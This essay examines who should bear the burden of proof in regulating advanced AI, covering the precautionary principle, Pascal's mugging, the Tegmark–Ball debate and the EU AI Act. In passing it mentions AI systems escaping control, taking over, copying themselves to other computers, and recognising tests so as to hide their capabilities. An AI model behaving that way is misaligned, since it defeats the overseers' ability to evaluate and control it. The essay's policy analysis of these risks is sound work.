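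Price's main example of the result of ignoring this rule is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. A NASA manager replied, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The engineers' own managers then overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. In effect, the managers made the engineers prove that the launch would fail, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100.

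Price applies the rule to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that dismissing a danger of that size takes very strong evidence, and that the editors had none to match the concerns of leading AI researchers. He doesn't claim to know that the danger is real. The rule is hard to fault as a guide to what deserves attention, because studying an unlikely disaster takes few resources.

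He goes further and suggests commercial aviation as a guide to how much risk people should accept. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. Price treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could destroy humanity. But a risk can be far too large to ignore and still be worth taking, as when a patient with a dangerous heart condition chooses risky surgery.

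### Rules for freedom

The philosopher Max More proposed a rival to the precautionary principle in the mid-2000s. According to *The Proactionary Principle*, the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so people who want to restrict it bear the burden of proof. More still allows restrictions, but he wants them to be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, and to take into account the opportunities that would be lost. A follower of More who thought AI was likely to kill everyone would therefore have good reason to support a strict restriction.

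The pro-acceleration essay that weighed a year's delay against ten percentage points of extinction risk comes to a similar rule, a "presumption of liberty". Its author argues that caution is not neutral, because a society can hold back a technology only by coercing people who want to develop it. The author also can't think of a case where extra caution before an event with enormous consequences clearly proved right, and doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly.

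The Industrial Revolution is a weak test, since nobody at the time had a serious argument that steam engines might kill everyone. Caution about single products has sometimes been right. Governments would have prevented decades of lead poisoning if they had listened to the experts who warned about leaded petrol in 1925. But the author is right that restrictions involve coercion, and it is reasonable to ask for a justification first.

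In an interview for the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, one speaker suggests making freedom to innovate the general rule and letting people enforce precaution in particular cases if they can justify it. This would work well for most inventions, but people would still have to argue about whether advanced AI is an exception and how much evidence is needed to treat it as one.

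### When doing nothing is also dangerous

Strict precaution gives no guidance when every option could do serious harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong precautionary principle "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both create risks and the principle forbids both. Launching a superintelligent system and delaying it could both cost a great many lives, so a regulator who must avoid every step that threatens grave harm can neither allow the launch nor delay it.

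In practice, people avoid the paralysis of the precautionary principle by leaving out some of the harms. Critics complain that nobody applies the principle to natural viruses or floods, as if nature were harmless. This is the most general form of the safe-baseline objection. Someone who uses the principle to forbid a launch but not a delay must think either that the world without advanced AI is fairly safe or that causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them. Many people hold the second view, and it may be correct, but they need to defend it openly because it doesn't follow from the principle alone.

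Price's figure from aviation has the same problem. Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 0.07% a year from dangers other than AI, which reaches Price's limit of one in 10 million in about 75 minutes. If a safe superintelligence would remove those dangers, spending a year to bring its own risk down to the limit would carry 7,000 times the risk the limit allows. Someone who doubts that AI would remove other dangers can be more patient. Either way, nobody can say how much risk is acceptable without considering the risk of waiting. This objection doesn't refute Price's advice to take unlikely disasters seriously, because people can consider the dangers of both launching and waiting.

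The presumption of liberty is less convincing when people endanger others than when they risk only themselves, as mountaineers do. In the debate, Ball mentions a company that sells genetically engineered bacteria for people to brush onto their teeth, supposedly to prevent cavities. According to him, customers keep the bacteria for life and infect everyone they kiss. The customers have agreed to this, but the people they kiss may not have. An AI that escaped control could harm billions of people who never chose to use it.

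How much proof people ask for also depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) use the example of fossil fuels in *Knowing and acting*. Companies gain from higher production without bearing the full cost of the pollution, so they have reason to act first and fix problems later. People who worry about their drinking water have reason to want more certainty beforehand. An AI company's shareholders are in a similar position to the fuel companies.

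Techno-optimists can reply that patients who die during a delay didn't consent to it either. They are right, so a lack of consent doesn't settle whether to launch. But the lack of consent does weaken the presumption of liberty, which normally protects people's right to make their own choices. A dying patient uses that right when taking an experimental drug, but a patient who wanted a company to launch a superintelligence would be accepting the risk for everyone else too.

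### How much evidence does a restriction need?

Instead of choosing a side in advance, people can let the possible losses determine the burden. Suppose a restriction costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk of a harm *H*. It is worthwhile if the probability of the harm without it is higher than

*C*/(*rH*).

This threshold falls as the harm grows. Suppose the restriction costs $10 billion and halves the risk, and a sceptical official initially puts the chance of the harm at 1 in 1,000. The table shows how probable the harm must be to justify the restriction, and how strong the evidence must be to persuade the official. Evidence of strength 20 is 20 times as likely to appear if the harm is coming as if it isn't.

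| Possible harm | Probability that justifies the restriction | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 20% | 250 |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 20 |
| $10 trillion | 0.2% | 2 |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.002% | None |

In the bottom row, the official's starting estimate of 0.1% is already 50 times as high as it needs to be to justify the restriction. Price's principle follows from this arithmetic, because the burden of proof has moved to opponents of the restriction, who now need evidence that is 50 times as likely to appear if the harm isn't coming as if it is.

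But the burden of proof moves back to a restriction's supporters as the restriction becomes more expensive. If the restriction cost $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the threshold in the bottom row would rise to 2%, and in the other rows no probability would be high enough to justify it. So a government needs little evidence to make AI companies report break-ins by their systems, but a great deal to ban those systems for decades. The threshold can be lower for a temporary restriction because it keeps options open, provided people will learn something before it ends.

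The official also needs a basis for the 1 in 1,000. Estimates of the risk from AI are so unreliable that two officials who accept the formula could start from different estimates and so disagree about who has to produce the evidence.

### Pascal's mugging

The formula leads to absurd results if the possible harm can grow without limit. Yudkowsky called the problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom later turned it into a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet looks like a good bet.

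Bostrom's estimate of 10^23 future people can have a similar effect on AI policy. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, a restriction that caused a million deaths would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one part in 10^17. Nobody could detect such a small change, or even tell whether the restriction raised or lowered the risk. A techno-optimist could reply that the restriction might raise the risk by the same amount, perhaps by slowing the economic growth that would pay for deflecting an asteroid. The 10^23 people would then count just as heavily against the restriction.

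The argument becomes a Pascal's mugging when the size of the harm makes up for a lack of evidence. One sign is that the conclusion would stay the same even if the probability of harm were a million times smaller. Another is that people have no better reason to expect the policy to lower the risk than to raise it. A policymaker who finds either sign should set aside the enormous estimate of harm and ask whether the policy makes sense for people now alive and the next few generations.

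Most arguments about AI risk don't depend on tiny probabilities. People insure their houses against fires with less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and many researchers put the risk from AI higher than that. Ball told Shapira that the chance of AI systems taking over and killing large numbers of people was about 0.01%. Even that matters without counting future generations. With eight billion people alive, it could mean 800,000 expected deaths, and a measure that halved the risk would prevent 400,000 of them. But if AI could prevent every death from disease and ageing, delaying it by two and a half days would also lead to about 400,000 deaths. So Ball's figure is a good reason to adopt safety measures that cause little delay, but a poor reason to delay AI for long.

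### Assuming that AI will destroy humanity

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes the method behind Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asking what could save it. Most discussions of existential risk instead assume that humanity will survive and ask what might go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues say their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising the arguments for danger.

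Under this reversal, optimists have to say what they are relying on. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that scientific barriers or a ban will prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the overall risk at or below 5%, that person must also think alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of working if both the barriers and the ban fail (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). Many people who dismiss stories of destruction as speculative have probably never asked whether they are that confident in alignment or oversight, which are also speculative.

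But starting from destruction is a way to organise the question, not evidence that destruction is likely. It also biases the estimate upward, as the philosopher Leonard Dung has objected, because the calculation counts any overlooked way of surviving as destruction. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, but they doubt that the limit is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels. He could have a reason that isn't on the list, but that would be unusual.

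The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is. People know why guests miss parties because they have been to many parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superintelligence. Dung suggests combining the survival stories with direct models of how AI might cause a catastrophe, which could provide a lower limit on the risk. This seems a better use of the reversal than letting either assumption settle the debate.

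Vredenburgh also points out that the result of a precautionary rule depends on how many decisions people judge at once. Suppose a government forbids any activity with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each new AI system adds a 0.01% chance. Every system passes, but together 1,000 of them carry a risk of about 9.5%. The precautionary principle doesn't specify whether a regulator should judge systems separately or together. This is partly a choice of baseline, because a company that says its new model adds almost nothing to the danger is counting everyone else's models as part of the baseline.

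Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of AI development also makes further development more likely, because society comes to depend on the technology. A regulator should count that effect too and impose a ban once the accumulated risk is too high, even if it is hard to tell when that happens. This is a good answer for a government with authority over the whole world, but Cappelen and colleagues admit that a ban in Europe alone would do little to reduce the danger while the United States and China kept developing AI.

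### The debate between Tegmark and Ball

In the debate with Ball, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. He said a law wouldn't have to define superintelligence. A company with a powerful system would have to show independent experts, as drug companies do, that the system met safety standards, including that the company could control it. He said that nuclear power companies, similarly, must calculate before building a reactor that it would melt down less than once in 10,000 years.

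Tegmark's example of what drug testing can prevent is thalidomide, which he said caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. His claim is wrong, but the real history supports his argument better. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, and very few of them were American because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety.

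Ball replied that aviation regulators don't require proof that a plane will never crash. They check specific claims, such as that a turbine blade meets a technical standard. He doubts that anyone could write a comparable list of claims for a system that can do almost anything. He also expects that people worried about their jobs would use a demand for proof to block useful systems that threaten nobody's life. He thinks researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group, which would then have a dangerous monopoly. He worries more about tyranny than about losing a race with China.

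Ball also made a version of the complaint about a static world, saying that people who try to foresee AI's dangers treat it "like a meteor" that hits a society where nobody reacts. He said that someone who had seen today's AI tools five years earlier would have expected them to destroy elections and put software engineers out of work, but that people adapted. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of gradual social harm, but a weaker reply to Tegmark, who fears a system that would leave people no time to adapt.

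Ball would rather let companies release systems and make them pay for any harm. Tegmark asked whom they would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case, or in a pandemic that does $100 trillion of damage, because no company could pay that much. His case against requiring proof then depends largely on his view that extinction is very unlikely and that regulation would do a lot of damage.

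Some people who fear extinction may also have a reason to prefer liability. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that governments may ban dangerous AI research only after a serious accident. A licensing system that prevented smaller accidents might therefore also prevent the ban, and leave humanity unprepared for one that causes extinction. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept the rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the accident's victims as a means to an end. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they want people to make use of accidents that happen anyway, not to cause them.

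Tegmark and Ball came closer on policy than the title of their debate suggests. Tegmark said he would be happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. Ball said he might support asking companies for guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the details. The main difference is that if nobody can produce convincing evidence, the company would have to wait under Tegmark's rule but could go ahead under Ball's.

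They also disagree about the size of the danger. Compared with Ball's 0.01%, Tegmark puts the chance of losing control above 90% if governments impose no safety standards. He bases this partly on a calculation in which one popular method of overseeing superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in the most optimistic scenario, although other methods might do better. If losing control meant that everyone died, halving a 90% risk would prevent 3.6 billion expected deaths. That would justify a delay of roughly 60 years, on the assumptions that justified two and a half days with Ball's estimate. So they could agree on who has to prove what and still recommend very different policies.

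### What the law asks of developers

In the debate, Tegmark complained that the United States regulated sandwiches more strictly than superintelligence. By then California had passed SB 53, a law for the largest AI developers that took effect in January 2026. It requires them to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but not to prove that a model is safe before they release it. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in 2026 doesn't change the legal burden, because it is voluntary.

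The European Union's AI Act divides the burdens more evenly. If a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model could cause harm on a large scale. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise, in which case it bears a literal burden of proof. Unless it succeeds, it has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. But it doesn't need a licence to release the model, and the Commission has to make the case for taking the model off the market.

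Tegmark wants companies to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This could answer part of Ball's objection about generality. A developer can't show that a general system will never do harm, but it may be able to show that the system can't reach the internet in a certain setting, or is too weak to copy itself to other computers. These claims are specific, like the ones about turbine blades, but they become harder to check if a system can recognise a test and hide what it can do.

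A safety case for launching a system doesn't show how dangerous it would be to hold the system back. Under More's principle, people who want to restrict the system would have to count that danger too. American agencies already have to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations against a baseline, and Congress could require an AI regulator to do the same whenever it blocked a system. The regulator would then have to publish its estimate of how many people might die while waiting for the system, and the company would have to publish its estimate of how many might die if it was wrong about the system's safety.
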